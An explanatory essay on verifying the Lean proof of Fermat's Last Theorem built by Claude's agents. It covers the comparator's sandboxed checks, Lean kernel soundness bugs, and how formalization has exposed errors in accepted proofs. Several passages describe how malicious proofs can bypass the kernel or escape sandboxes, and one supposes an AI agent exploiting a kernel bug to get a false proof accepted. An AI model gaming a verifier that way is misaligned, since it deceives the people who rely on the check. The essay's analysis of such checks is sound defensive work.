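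Chen and colleagues recommend that people audit a small core of statements: the goal, the definitions it uses and the main intermediate results. To help someone who cannot read Lean, an agent that has not seen the source translates each formal statement back into ordinary mathematics, and the person compares the translation with the source. In the run on Fermat's Last Theorem, the only Lean that people wrote was the one-line goal. Claude's agents wrote all the other statements and usually checked whether they were true before trying to prove them.

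These reviews could miss errors. On the last evening, another agent objected to a lemma that Claude had approved. Claude had inferred that two maps f and g into a group must be equal if r · f = r · g. This is wrong in general, because on a clock face, for example, twice 1 and twice 7 are both 2 o'clock. Claude found its mistake and decided to post a correction. If nobody had noticed, agents might have spent hours on a lemma they could not prove, but the final theorem would not have been at risk.

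### From the platform to a single build

The final card changed to "Proved" at about 10 pm Eastern time on 17 August. Twenty-five minutes later, a team member asked in the chat whether the whole theorem was now formalized. Claude replied that the platform checks cards one at a time, and that the honest description for the moment was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

It also explained that, in the recheck, programs would download every card again and compile it from source, away from the platform. They would compare the type of each proof with its card and allow each proof to use only the three standard axioms and the cards it had declared as imports. They would also confirm that no imports were circular and that every chain of imports ended in something proved. Anthropic's team recompiled all 29,511 cards the next morning.

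On 19 August the team built everything as a single Lean project. This required work on duplicate declarations, which Claude had expected to take about a week. In a single project, each file uses the finished theorems from earlier files instead of placeholders. Lean also does not compile files that import each other in a circle. `#print axioms` can then trace the final theorem back to its axioms, and the build stops with an error unless these are exactly the three standard ones.

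The final card states the theorem for positive integers and exponents greater than 2, in roughly Fermat's words. The build also derives Mathlib's `FermatLastTheorem` from it, which only requires turning "not zero" into "positive" three times. This derivation is useful mainly because people outside Anthropic wrote Mathlib's version before the run began.

### The comparator

For everyday work, a successful build with a clean list of axioms is usually enough. Lean's guide to validating proofs calls for further checks if the author might be trying to deceive, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones. This is sensible, because a program inside a Lean file can bypass the kernel, and during compilation it could even change the separate file where the reader wrote the statement to be proved.

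A tool called lean4checker gives intermediate protection. It reads the proofs that Lean saved during the build and sends them through the kernel again, which catches theorems that bypassed the kernel the first time. But it assumes the saved files are in a valid format, and an attacker could exploit that by crafting an invalid file.

The comparator goes further. According to the documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, the Lean developers originally wrote it for AIMO, a series of competitions for AI systems in mathematics. The person who runs it supplies a challenge file containing the statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. For Fermat's Last Theorem it needs only two lines, and Lean's website poses the theorem as a problem in nearly this form:

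```lean
import Mathlib
theorem fermat_last_theorem : FermatLastTheorem := by sorry
```

The other side supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. The comparator then takes six steps:

1. It builds the challenge in a sandbox, an enclosed environment in which code can read files but can write to hardly anything outside the project's build folder.
2. It exports the resulting terms from Lean with a separate tool, again in a sandbox.
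3. It does the same with the solution.
4. It checks that every declaration used in the statement is identical in the two exports, including the basic declarations that the kernel treats specially.
5. It checks that the proof uses no axioms except those on a list of permitted ones.
6. It sends everything in the solution through Lean's kernel from the beginning.

The fourth step would expose Loreaux's and Miller's jokes, because the types of their theorems no longer match the challenge. The fifth would reject the Trail of Bits proof. The sixth catches theorems that the kernel never checked.

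If all six steps succeed, the documentation guarantees that the solution proves the statement in the challenge, that it uses only permitted axioms and that the kernel accepts it. The guarantee has six conditions. The person running the comparator has to:

- trust the challenge file, everything it imports and the project's configuration
- not have compiled the solution, or any other suspect file, beforehand
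- have the sandbox program and the export tool installed
- trust that the sandbox works and that the solution cannot break out of it
- trust Lean's kernel, or, with an optional setting, trust that at least one of Lean's kernel and nanoda is correct
- not run the comparator from an account with administrator rights.

The sandbox also depends on the operating system and the hardware. The documentation mentions a weakness in the current sandbox program that a future version of Linux will fix, and recommends a command that guards against it in the meantime.

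The comparator cannot check whether the challenge states the right problem. This matters when the challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. In one example from the documentation, the solver must supply a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and the intended answer is "true" or "false". A solver can instead supply the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. The documentation therefore requires an additional check, possibly by a person, for challenges of this kind. Fermat's Last Theorem is not one of them, because it leaves no definition to fill in.

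Anthropic ran the comparator on the files it released. The reference statement came from a file that imports only Mathlib, and the comparator found that the solution proves exactly this statement from the three axioms. Anthropic's two accounts differ slightly about which form of the statement it used. The announcement refers to Mathlib's statement, while Claude's assessment mentions the elementary form that the team fixed in advance. Since the build derives Mathlib's form from the elementary one, a reader can rely on either.

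Anthropic also ran nanoda, the kernel written in Rust, with two small patches to make it faster, and it accepted every declaration. Anthropic has published the patches and says that they don't change the typing rules. However, the patched version differs from the nanoda that others have tested, and a change made for speed can introduce an error. Such an error would matter here only if it let through a mistake that Lean's official kernel had also missed. Anyone can read the patches or run the original program, which is slower.

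### Buzzard's run and the cost of repeating it

The best-known check from outside Anthropic is Buzzard's. On 4 September he reported on Xena that "it checks out", and that he had compiled the code, which he counted at over 13.4 million lines, and run the comparator on it.

Buzzard had good reason to look carefully, since he leads the project that Claude overtook, but his run was not fully independent. Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory, and he does not make clear in his post whether he did the checking there. He also mentions compiling the code before running the comparator. If he did both on the same system, the run did not strictly meet the second condition in the documentation. That would make a difference only if someone had planted a program in the proof.

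Buzzard also looked for a hack. According to The Next Web, he asked an AI agent to find every line in the repository that was neither a definition nor a proof. He read the roughly 100 lines it returned, which defined a tactic for convenience. Because of this, and because the code visibly develops the mathematics that the proof needs, he concluded that a hack was extremely unlikely. The agent could have missed some lines, so the search supports the other checks but could not replace them.

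Few people can easily repeat the full check. A clean build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 gibibytes of memory, or about 560 core-hours. An eight-core laptop would not have enough memory, and even if it did, the build would take around three days. Buzzard found that the code takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, although it has only about six times as many lines.

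The proof is so long partly because Claude's agents proved each card in isolation and often proved the same lemma again. About a fifth of all lines in the proof files are exact copies of declarations elsewhere in the project, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Automatically generated preambles, which keep each proof's surroundings fixed, make up 31 percent of the code by size. Lean normally stops a step that takes too much computation, but about 11,700 files override the default limit, in some cases raising it to 2,000 times the default or removing it.

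Each check also applies only to particular files and a particular version of Lean. When the project moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files changed, and 5,672 of those needed individual repairs. The statement stayed the same, but the kernel has to check the repaired proofs again.

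## How the checker itself can be wrong

A new version of Lean can include a new kernel, which mattered in 2026 because Lean's developers fixed eight soundness bugs between 22 July and 14 September. A soundness bug lets Lean accept a proof of something false. Any one of them could in principle undermine a formal proof, since every theorem, including Fermat's, follows from False. The fault that Trail of Bits exploited lay outside the kernel and added an entry to the list of axioms, but a theorem that passes because of a soundness bug can have a list with no unexpected entries.

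### The bugs of July and August 2026

Patrick Hulin found the first of these bugs with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and Lean's developers fixed it in version 4.32.1 on 22 July. When the kernel checks the body of a function, it replaces the function's argument with a free variable, which is a temporary name with a declared type. A finished declaration must not contain free variables, because they have no meaning outside that check. The kernel enforced this rule for definitions and theorems but not for "opaque" declarations, whose values are hidden from later proofs. A malicious program could use this omission to get any theorem accepted. According to Lean (2026), however, the program would have to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already has more direct ways to do this. The bug therefore does not affect the comparator.

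On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Kumar's code contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it.

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explained what had happened in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported it. The developers pushed a fix an hour later, and version 4.32.2 came out the same day.

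The fault was in the way the kernel handles nested inductive types. A harmless example is a type of trees:

```lean
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

A tree is a node with a list of smaller trees, so the definition of `Tree` uses `Tree` inside another inductive type, `List`. The kernel generates an auxiliary type, a copy of `List` made specially for trees, and checks it together with `Tree`. Suppose `List` also had a parameter, such as a number, that none of its constructors mention. This "phantom" parameter would disappear from the copy, and the kernel never checked the value supplied for it, which could be text where a number belongs. Such an ill-typed term could be used to make the kernel accept a proof of False.

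Lean's frontend, which processes ordinary source text, does check these arguments, so only a program that sends the declaration straight to the kernel can exploit the bug. The comparator alone offers no protection, because the bad term survives the export and the same kernel accepts it again. De Moura calls this an error in the implementation rather than in Lean's theory, so Carneiro's consistency proof is unaffected.

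Version 4.33.0 followed on 10 August. Lean (2026) lists twelve changes to the kernel in that release, including the two fixes just described. Five of the twelve closed known soundness bugs:

| What went wrong | First fixed in | Could deceive the comparator? |
|---|---|---|
| Free variables in opaque declarations | 4.32.1 | No |
| Unchecked arguments for phantom parameters | 4.32.2 | Yes |
| Universe levels that may turn out to be `Prop` | 4.33.0 | Yes |
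| User-chosen names that clash with the kernel's own names for nested types | 4.33.0 | No |
| A fault in the module system | 4.33.0 | No |

A sixth change added another check for free variables, which fixed a possible soundness problem that would not have affected the comparator. Most of the other changes only make the kernel stricter as a precaution.

The bug about universe levels is dangerous because propositions follow special rules. For example, the statement that there is a natural number n with n = n can be proved using 0 or using 1, but by proof irrelevance the two proofs are equal. If one could extract the number from a proof, 0 would equal 1. The kernel therefore has to restrict what can be extracted from a proof, which requires it to identify which types are propositions. A universe level can be an expression with variables that equals the level of `Prop` for some values and not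 for others. A kernel that doesn't handle this case may apply the looser rules for ordinary data.

### What a second kernel can and cannot catch

Several kernels are useful because disagreements between them expose bugs that none would catch alone, according to a presentation by Lean (2026). In 2022, for example, a bug in the official kernel's arithmetic made it accept a false proof, which nanoda rejected. Other proof assistants have such bugs too. Early in 2026 an AI-assisted search found seven in the kernel of Rocq, formerly called Coq. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, writes about the Collatz affair without gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle as well.

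The Collatz affair was more worrying because the disproof also passed nanoda. nanoda does check the arguments for phantom parameters, but the copy used was a week old and had an unrelated bug. It did not verify the name of the type in a projection, a term that picks one field out of a structure. Kumar's proof was built so that the expression Lean's kernel never checked was one that the old nanoda accepted. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug independently, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report.

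A false theorem gets past both Lean's kernel and nanoda only if both wrongly accept the same invalid proof. An honest mistake is unlikely to produce a proof that Lean's kernel wrongly accepts, and much less likely to produce one that both accept. Someone trying to deceive both kernels can choose the proof, so they need only one such proof to exist. Two unrelated bugs, one in each kernel, can be enough, because a single term can exploit both.

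Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both bugs were found in the same month because models able to find them had just become available. De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because deceiving both programs took two separate bugs, but that users need current versions of both. Lean (2026) gives the same advice to anyone who has to guard against malicious proofs.

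The defence can also fail more simply, when two checkers share code. Lean4Lean, Carneiro's kernel, had the phantom bug too, because he had ported its treatment of inductive types from the official kernel. Running it as a second check would not have helped in this case, even though it is a separate program in a different language.

Both kernels also get their input from the export program that the comparator's documentation calls for. If the exporter left something out, both kernels would check the same incomplete file. Comparing the challenge with the solution might not reveal the error either, because the same program exports both.

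### What the Lean Kernel Arena tests

A kernel can be wrong in two ways, by accepting an invalid proof or by rejecting a valid one. Lean Kernel Arena tests for both. In the round under way in late November 2026, it ran 36 checkers, written in languages that included COBOL, Fortran and TeX. The test suite has 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid proofs and 30 corner cases in which either answer is acceptable. Checkers are ranked first by how few invalid proofs they accept, so a kernel that rejects some valid proofs places above one that accepts some invalid ones. A checker may decline a test that needs a feature it lacks.

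Version 4.35.0 of the official kernel gave the correct answer on all 247 tests that had an expected outcome. nanoda rejected all the invalid proofs, accepted 148 of the valid ones and declined the other two. Nine of the 36 checkers accepted at least one invalid proof, for a total of 29 wrong acceptances.

At least sixteen of these 29 errors occurred on tests of nested inductive types, the part of the kernel where the Collatz bug was. Six checkers gave the wrong result on the same test, which covers the computation rules for nested types. Judging by their names, the six include two pairs of variants of the same program, so the error seems to have occurred in four separate projects. Programmers who work independently tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, so the overlap A ∩ B is probably larger than if the kernels failed at random.

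A perfect score is also limited evidence that a kernel is correct. Anyone can download most of the test suite and develop a kernel against it, and many of the invalid proofs test for known kinds of bugs, so a kernel that passes can still have an undiscovered one. The suite does not include the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and its largest valid test is Mathlib.

### Which versions checked the Lean proof

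Claude's agents used Lean 4.30, which predates all of these fixes. The fixed kernel in 4.33.0 had been out for a week when the final card changed to "Proved" on 17 August, but the project had started on the older version.

The project then moved to Lean 4.33. Claude describes the move in the assessment Anthropic obtained about two weeks after the run, so it happened before the release on 4 September. The comparator therefore replayed the released files in Lean's own kernel with the July and August fixes in place, including fixes for the two bugs that could make the comparator wrongly accept a proof.

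Anthropic's account mentions the speed patches to nanoda but does not give its version or the point release of 4.33. A copy of nanoda from late August would contain the fix for the projection bug, but one from early July would not. Even with the older copy, a Collatz-style proof would have passed only if the kernel also had the phantom bug, which was no longer present in 4.33.

Thousands of proof files needed repairs after the move, more likely because of a change elsewhere in 4.33.0 than because the stricter kernel had exposed bad proofs. Lean now compares types more cautiously when it fills in missing parts of a term, and the developers singled this out as the change most likely to cause trouble for existing projects. Typically the theorem is still true, but a tactic stops applying a lemma that it used to apply, and the author has to give it more help.

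Ten days after the release, version 4.34.0 fixed three more faults. Lean (2026) credits Daniel Selsam of OpenAI with finding all three using the company's internal models. The faults affect the Lean proof in different ways.

One flaw was in how Lean's kernel tested whether two expressions were equal. To save time, the kernel stored earlier results by grouping expressions it had found equal. If it had already matched A with B and B with C, it treated A and C as equal too, even where its incomplete test would have failed to match them directly. The result could therefore depend on the order of comparisons, and a carefully built input could exploit this to derive False. An OpenAI agent produced two different exploits, and nanoda catches both.

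Another fault was in how Lean's runtime, the code on which the official kernel runs, manages memory. The runtime keeps a 32-bit count of the references to each object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could create enough references to overflow the count, and then reuse memory that was still needed. The machine that built the Lean proof had far more memory than that. But nanoda doesn't use Lean's runtime, so this fault cannot affect it.

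The remaining fault matters most here because nanoda also accepted the false proof. The kernel has to determine whether a type is a proposition before it allows a projection from it. If the calculation got stuck, the kernel treated the type as a non-proposition instead of rejecting the term. One could then extract data from a proof, which leads to 0 = 1 as described above. Anthropic's checks predate the fix, so in principle an invalid proof of this kind could have passed both kernels.

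Rerunning the exported files through a newer kernel would close this gap. Lean's developers believe that Lean4Lean never had the bug, so it would be a useful third check in this case, despite its shared code. The rerun could be quick, since the fastest kernel in the Arena checks Mathlib in 63 seconds of computing time. The Lean proof takes twenty times as long to compile as Mathlib. If the same ratio holds for checking, that kernel would need about twenty minutes, given enough memory.

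### An accident or a deliberate deception

These bugs seem very hard to trigger by accident. Lean's developers say that all three faults from September need deliberately constructed input, and ordinary source code cannot reach the phantom bug. Mathlib offers some further evidence, because the Arena's official kernel, with all the fixes in place, still accepts the whole library. Lean users had formalized more than 270,000 theorems by June 2026. If honest users regularly triggered soundness bugs by accident, some part of Mathlib should have failed when the developers fixed them.

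Accidentally getting an invalid Lean proof past the kernel would also have required two errors that fit together. Claude would have had to state a false lemma, or attempt an invalid proof of a true one, and then write a term with exactly the defect that the kernel overlooks. False lemmas did occur. On the ninth day the agents discovered that a statement was false as written, corrected it, and within three hours had proved the whole branch that depended on it. But most of the steps came from a published argument that number theorists had studied for thirty years, so a valid proof usually existed. An agent working on an open conjecture has no such assurance, and a kernel bug may be the only way it can get a proof accepted.

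Deliberate deception is harder to exclude by such arguments. The Collatz disproof shows that work with an AI can produce a proof that exploits two kernels at once, and an AI system pushed to close a goal might do this without any person intending it. Nobody would have been suspicious of a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, either, because it only confirms what everyone believes. People looked for a bug in Kumar's proof because a refutation of the Collatz conjecture is astonishing.

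However, an agent that has a proof of False can prove the final theorem in one line, so it has no reason to construct Hecke algebras or spend days on Mazur's theorem. Using the bug to prove only one difficult lemma would fit the length of the proof better, but it would still require unusual declarations or programs that interact with the kernel directly. Buzzard searched the repository and found no suspicious programs. His search was not exhaustive, but together with the fixed kernel and nanoda, it makes a hidden exploit very unlikely.

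### Failures below the kernel

A correct kernel can still give a wrong answer if the software it runs on fails. GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with large numbers, had bugs in versions before 6.3.0 that could make Lean unsound in rare cases, so Lean 4.34.0 blocks builds that use them. kirancodes.me's *Who watches the watchers* describes an experiment on a compression program with a proof of correctness in Lean. Over a weekend, a Claude agent ran more than 105 million tests on the program. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, in a function that reserves memory for arrays. The error was present in every version of Lean up to then. The experiment did not use the error to prove False, but the correctness proof had assumed that this code worked.

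A hardware error, such as a flipped bit in memory, is a smaller concern for a finished proof. It would have to turn a rejection into an acceptance, but most random changes would cause a crash or a spurious error message. To go unnoticed, it would also have to recur whenever someone repeated the check. A fault in the sandbox matters only if the solution contains code written to escape it.

### How these failures compare with those of referees

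Referees get tired, defer to an author's reputation and share assumptions with the author. Even Katz missed the gap in Wiles's argument the first time. Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues warn in *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* that proofs are now stretching the limits of human comprehension, which makes such lapses more likely. A kernel applies the same rules to all 13 million lines, regardless of Claude's reputation.

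The AI agents that reviewed statements during the run had weaknesses much closer to a human referee's. On the last morning, Claude reported that it had approved a false lemma because it had settled one case by argument instead of computing it. Another agent did the computation and found a counterexample. Nobody had yet tried to prove the lemma, but if someone had, the kernel would have been the next safeguard.

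Two referees trained in the same school may both accept a step that an outsider would question. Software checkers can also share errors, as when Lean4Lean inherited the phantom bug along with the official kernel's code. In both cases, adding a checker with a different background helps more than adding another of the same sort.

An attacker can privately test millions of invalid proofs against a kernel until one passes, and that proof will then pass on every computer running the same version. An attacker couldn't make so many attempts on a human referee. Katz, for example, would soon have stopped reading if an author had sent him a new false argument every day.

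A kernel bug also puts every proof in the system in doubt, while a referee's oversight usually affects one paper and whatever builds on it. But the damage from a kernel bug is much easier to repair. Gopinathan needed three days to reduce the Collatz disproof to an example that anyone could run, and the developers needed an hour to fix the kernel. After that, a computer can recheck all of Mathlib in minutes. If a journal learned that one of its referees had been careless for years, it would have to find new referees for every paper that person had approved.

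## What machine checking has found in other proofs that experts had accepted

People who formalize an accepted proof nearly always find mistakes in it, and so far the theorem has nearly always turned out to be true anyway. How serious the mistakes were and how much doubt there was beforehand varied a good deal.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no packing of equal balls is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges, which fills π/√18 of space, or about 74 percent. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof in 1998 that combined a long written argument with large computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of twelve referees, who reported after years of work that they were 99 percent certain it was correct. According to an account by the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias, quoted in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*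 (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015), the referees checked many specific assertions in detail and found every one essentially correct. This convinced them that the approach worked, but they had checked only samples, whereas Katz read every line of his part of Wiles's manuscript. The full proof appeared in 2006 without complete certification from the referees.

By then Hales had already announced, in January 2003, that he would have the proof checked by machine. His project, Flyspeck, used the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. The formal statement describes a packing of balls of radius 1 by the set V of their centres, any two of which are at least 2 apart. For every such V there has to be a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, a sphere of radius r around the origin contains at most

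πr³/√18 + cr²

of the centres. Dividing by r³ turns this count into a density, and the error term becomes c/r, which disappears as the sphere grows.

The proof also needed three bodies of calculation: nearly a thousand nonlinear inequalities, a computer-generated list of all the "tame" graphs that could describe a counterexample, and a large collection of linear programs to rule these graphs out. The most difficult of the three took about 5,000 processor hours to verify. HOL Light did not check everything in one session. Its main theorem assumes the inequalities and the list of graphs, which the team proved separately, using Isabelle for the list. A reader therefore has to confirm that the statement about the list proved in Isabelle matches the one assumed in HOL Light. The Lean proof is checked in a single build, so its readers don't have to make this comparison.

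The team corrected hundreds of small errors. The most significant was in the "main estimate", technically the hardest part of the original text. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) lists errata and completes an argument left incomplete in the original. Hales had claimed that for the main estimate one may assume certain regions are simple polygons (their outlines do not cross themselves), but he had not fully justified this.

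Flyspeck verified the Kepler conjecture, but it did not check the proof that the referees had read. Hales rewrote the argument to make it easier to formalize, using a different way of dividing space that Christian Marchal had found and leaving much more of the work to computers. Hales and colleagues therefore say they cannot assert that the original proof is free of errors. Nobody has resolved the referees' last one percent of doubt about that proof, but that doubt no longer matters to anyone who only wants to know whether the conjecture is true.

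### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist in Bonn, asked for a machine check because he was not sure of his own proof. He and Dustin Clausen had been developing condensed mathematics, a replacement for topological spaces that works better with algebra. To make it work over the real numbers, they needed a theorem about what they call liquid vector spaces. For real numbers 0 < p′ < p ≤ 1, it states that

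Extⁱ(M, V) = 0 for all i ≥ 1,

where V is a certain kind of complete normed space that depends on p, and M is a space of measures that depends on p′. Ext groups measure obstructions. The first one, for example, describes the ways of combining V and M into a larger object that does not simply split into the two again.

In December 2020 Scholze explained on Buzzard's blog why he wanted the theorem formalized. He had spent much of 2019 on the proof and still had small doubts about it. Study groups around the world were reading his lectures on the subject, but as far as he knew, none had reached this proof. He also thought the theorem might be his most important so far. Unlike the proof of the Kepler conjecture, this one had been examined by hardly anyone except the two people who wrote it, and experts accepted it mainly because of who had written it.

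A group led by Johan Commelin took up the challenge in Lean. By the end of May 2021 they had formalized the technical core, the part that worried Scholze, and in July 2022 they finished the whole theorem. Scholze reported that his written proof was correct up to the usual small imprecisions, though one of these had made him nervous for a day. It concerned quotients of normed spaces. The norm of a class in the quotient is the infimum of its members' norms, which no member has to attain. For example, the numbers 1 + 1/2, 1 + 1/3, 1 + 1/4 and so on have infimum 1, but none of them equals 1. The written proof did not account for this. Minor changes fixed it, but Scholze thought a human reader would probably have missed the problem, which was exactly the sort of oversight he had feared.

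The group also found that a simpler construction could replace one of the heavier tools in the proof, and Scholze said he came to better understand why the argument works. Both contributions came from the people writing the formal proof, not from the kernel.

### A lemma from 1965

Buzzard's own project on Fermat's Last Theorem ran into an error nobody had been looking for. It concerned divided powers, which stand in for the expressions xⁿ/n! in number systems where one cannot always divide by n!. A divided power structure supplies elements γₙ(x) that obey the same rules as xⁿ/n!, such as

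γₘ(x) · γₙ(x) = (m + n)!/(m! n!) · γₘ₊ₙ(x).

In the 3-adic integers, the multiples of 3 have a divided power structure. For example, 3³/3! is 9/2, which is also a multiple of 3 because 2 has an inverse in the 3-adic integers. Buzzard's modern route to Fermat's Last Theorem uses crystalline cohomology, a standard tool of modern number theory that is built on divided powers.

The basic construction goes back to a 1965 paper by Norbert Roby. While formalizing it, Antoine Chambert-Loir of Université Paris Cité found that the proof of one of its lemmas does not work. Buzzard reported this in December 2024. The experts he told were not alarmed, because people had used crystalline cohomology for about fifty years without reaching a contradiction. Brian Conrad soon pointed him to a different proof, in an appendix to a textbook by Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus. When Buzzard mentioned this to Ogus,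 he learned that the appendix had errors of its own, which Ogus thought he could fix.

*New Scientist* covered the story as a mistake in a 60-year-old proof that mathematicians had found and quickly fixed. Wheeler (2024) forwarded the report to the mailing list of another proof system in *Article "Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof"*. He saw it as support for an old argument among people who formalize mathematics, that their work exposes errors that have gone unnoticed for years. The experts were also right that the theory was sound, but their confidence came from decades of successful use rather than from the proof in the literature. A student who followed the citations back to Roby would have found an argument that fails. The abstract of Buzzard's talk *Formalizing Fermat* (2025) lists the holes his project had poked in "some old mathematics" among its unexpected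 consequences.

### The classification of finite simple groups

A finite group describes the symmetries of something, such as the 24 rotations of a cube. Every finite group is built from simple groups, somewhat as every whole number is built from primes. According to the classification of finite simple groups, each one is cyclic of prime order, an alternating group, a member of one of sixteen families "of Lie type", or one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups.

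The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups covers about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Nobody could referee it as a whole, and it turned out to be incomplete after Daniel Gorenstein announced in the early 1980s that it was finished. One large case, the "quasithin" groups, had no complete published proof until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith supplied one in 2004.

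The company Axiom Math released a formal version in Lean on 26 October 2026. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and that the result has about 43.1 million lines, more than three times as many as the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Most of the problems they found in the published arguments were minor: misprints, wrong table entries and omitted hypotheses. Axiom counts 34 "noteworthy deviations" from the published record that had to be resolved, roughly one for every 440 pages, although Axiom itself judged what was noteworthy.

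The worst of them concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Its subject takes a few definitions, which Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, sets out:

- O(G) is the largest normal subgroup of G with an odd number of elements. (A subgroup is normal if conjugating by any element of G maps it to itself.)
- An involution is an element t that is not the identity but whose square is.
- The centralizer C(t) consists of all elements of G that commute with t.
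- G is unbalanced if, for some involution t, O(C(t)) is not contained in O(G).

A small example is A₇, the group of even permutations of seven objects. Let t swap 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. Any permutation that commutes with t maps the set {5, 6, 7} to itself, so the three rotations of these objects form a normal subgroup of C(t) with an odd number of elements. But A₇ is simple, so O(A₇) contains only the identity, and A₇ is unbalanced.

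The Unbalanced Group Theorem classifies the unbalanced groups, and the proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on it. Axiom's team found counterexamples to an assertion that the theorem's 1986 proof needs, and had to find a different proof, which they did. The project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, refers to an accompanying paper on the flaw and the alternative proof. Cook points out that this paper is titled "The Unbalanced Group Theorem", rather than after the much more famous classification, because the new mathematics is in the work on that theorem.

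The false assertion went unnoticed for forty years, while mathematicians in many fields relied on the classification. Because the classification was true, using it could not expose the error, as with the gaps in Kummer's work. This is the clearest case so far in which a formalization found an error in the accepted literature, rather than a vague or incomplete argument, and new research was needed to correct it.

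The formal classification is weaker than the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in one respect, because its statement takes far more than a few lines to read. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library. Around 5,600 of those lines hold the crucial definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it.

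That evidence is better than it may sound, but it only guards against definitions that leave out a group. If the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, described some other group by mistake, the real Monster would be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and the kernel should reject any attempted proof. But if the definition of one of the families included groups that do not belong there, the theorem would become easier to prove, and the kernel would accept the proof.

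### What these cases say about other theorems

All four theorems still hold. Three of the repairs were small or already available. The fourth required a new argument for one component, and the other parts of the classification could then use the Unbalanced Group Theorem as before. In a less famous case, Sébastien Gouëzel found a gap in a 2013 paper by Vladimir Shchur on hyperbolic geometry while formalizing its main theorem in Isabelle. The two published a corrected proof in 2019, and that theorem also holds.

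People choose to formalize famous theorems, which have had many readers, so the results of formalization don't show that accepted theorems in general are rarely false. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that neither Fermat's Last Theorem nor Maryna Viazovska's results on sphere packing in higher dimensions, which an AI company formalized in February 2026, were seriously in doubt. The same selection applies to the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry that mathematicians have been writing and using since 2005. Axiom announced a formal version of it in November 2026 in *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*.

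The cases are also skewed toward true theorems, because nobody can finish formalizing a false one. The attempt ends with a corrected statement or an abandoned project, and neither outcome appears on a list of formalized theorems such as Wiedijk's. Published theorems are sometimes false. In 1991 Vladimir Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem to which Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample in 1998. Voevodsky did not accept that the theorem was wrong until 2013. The episode involved no formalization, but it was one of his reasons for turning to proof assistants, and he became a leading advocate of them.

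The count of errors is probably too low, even for the theorems that machine checking confirmed. Hales's team formalized a rewritten proof, so their check would not have found any mistakes in the parts of the original they replaced.

For ordinary papers there is only anecdotal evidence. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, had AI read a few dozen published papers in areas that interest him. It flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five himself. One was in his own 2023 paper, in a calculation he had wondered about for some time. He chose the papers himself, and the AI read ordinary prose rather than checking a formalization, so it may have missed other errors. Still, five in a few dozen is a high rate for refereed work. He remarks that published mistakes range from a missing hypothesis to a theorem that is false as stated, and that authors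 rarely correct them in public.

A fairer sample would take theorems from a journal instead of from a list of famous results. Buzzard's group has started to build one. In December 2025 he wrote in the forum thread *a-dataset-of-modern-formalized-theorem-statements* (Ilin and Buzzard, 2025) that they were working on papers from the *Annals* since 2020, but that it would seem ridiculous to publish just ten statements. In August 2026 he released fifty, announced in Xena's *The Annals Challenge*. They cover about 20 percent of the papers the journal has published since 2020. The dataset contains no proofs. One part of the challenge is to state more theorems. The project's funder, Renaissance Philanthropy, also intends the statements as targets for AI systems that formalize proofs (*A Dataset of Modern Formalized Theorem Statements*). Nobody appears to have published results yet.

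If AI systems prove all fifty, that would be reassuring but not decisive. Even if 6 percent of such theorems were false, a random sample of fifty would include no false ones about 5 percent of the time. The sample is also not random, because Buzzard's team could include only theorems whose objects they could define in Lean. Xena lists Fukaya categories and certain automorphic representations among the objects that make theorems in the remaining papers so hard to state. A system could also find a different proof, which would confirm the theorem without testing the published proof.

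Automorphic representations belong to the Langlands program, the part of number theory where Buzzard most expects trouble. Papers there sometimes assume results "known to the experts" that nobody has written down in full. He predicts in his September post on Xena that machines will "ruthlessly flag arguments which are incomplete", and that mathematicians will then learn whether his worries about the field are justified.

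## What the machine check adds to Wiles's proof and what it leaves out

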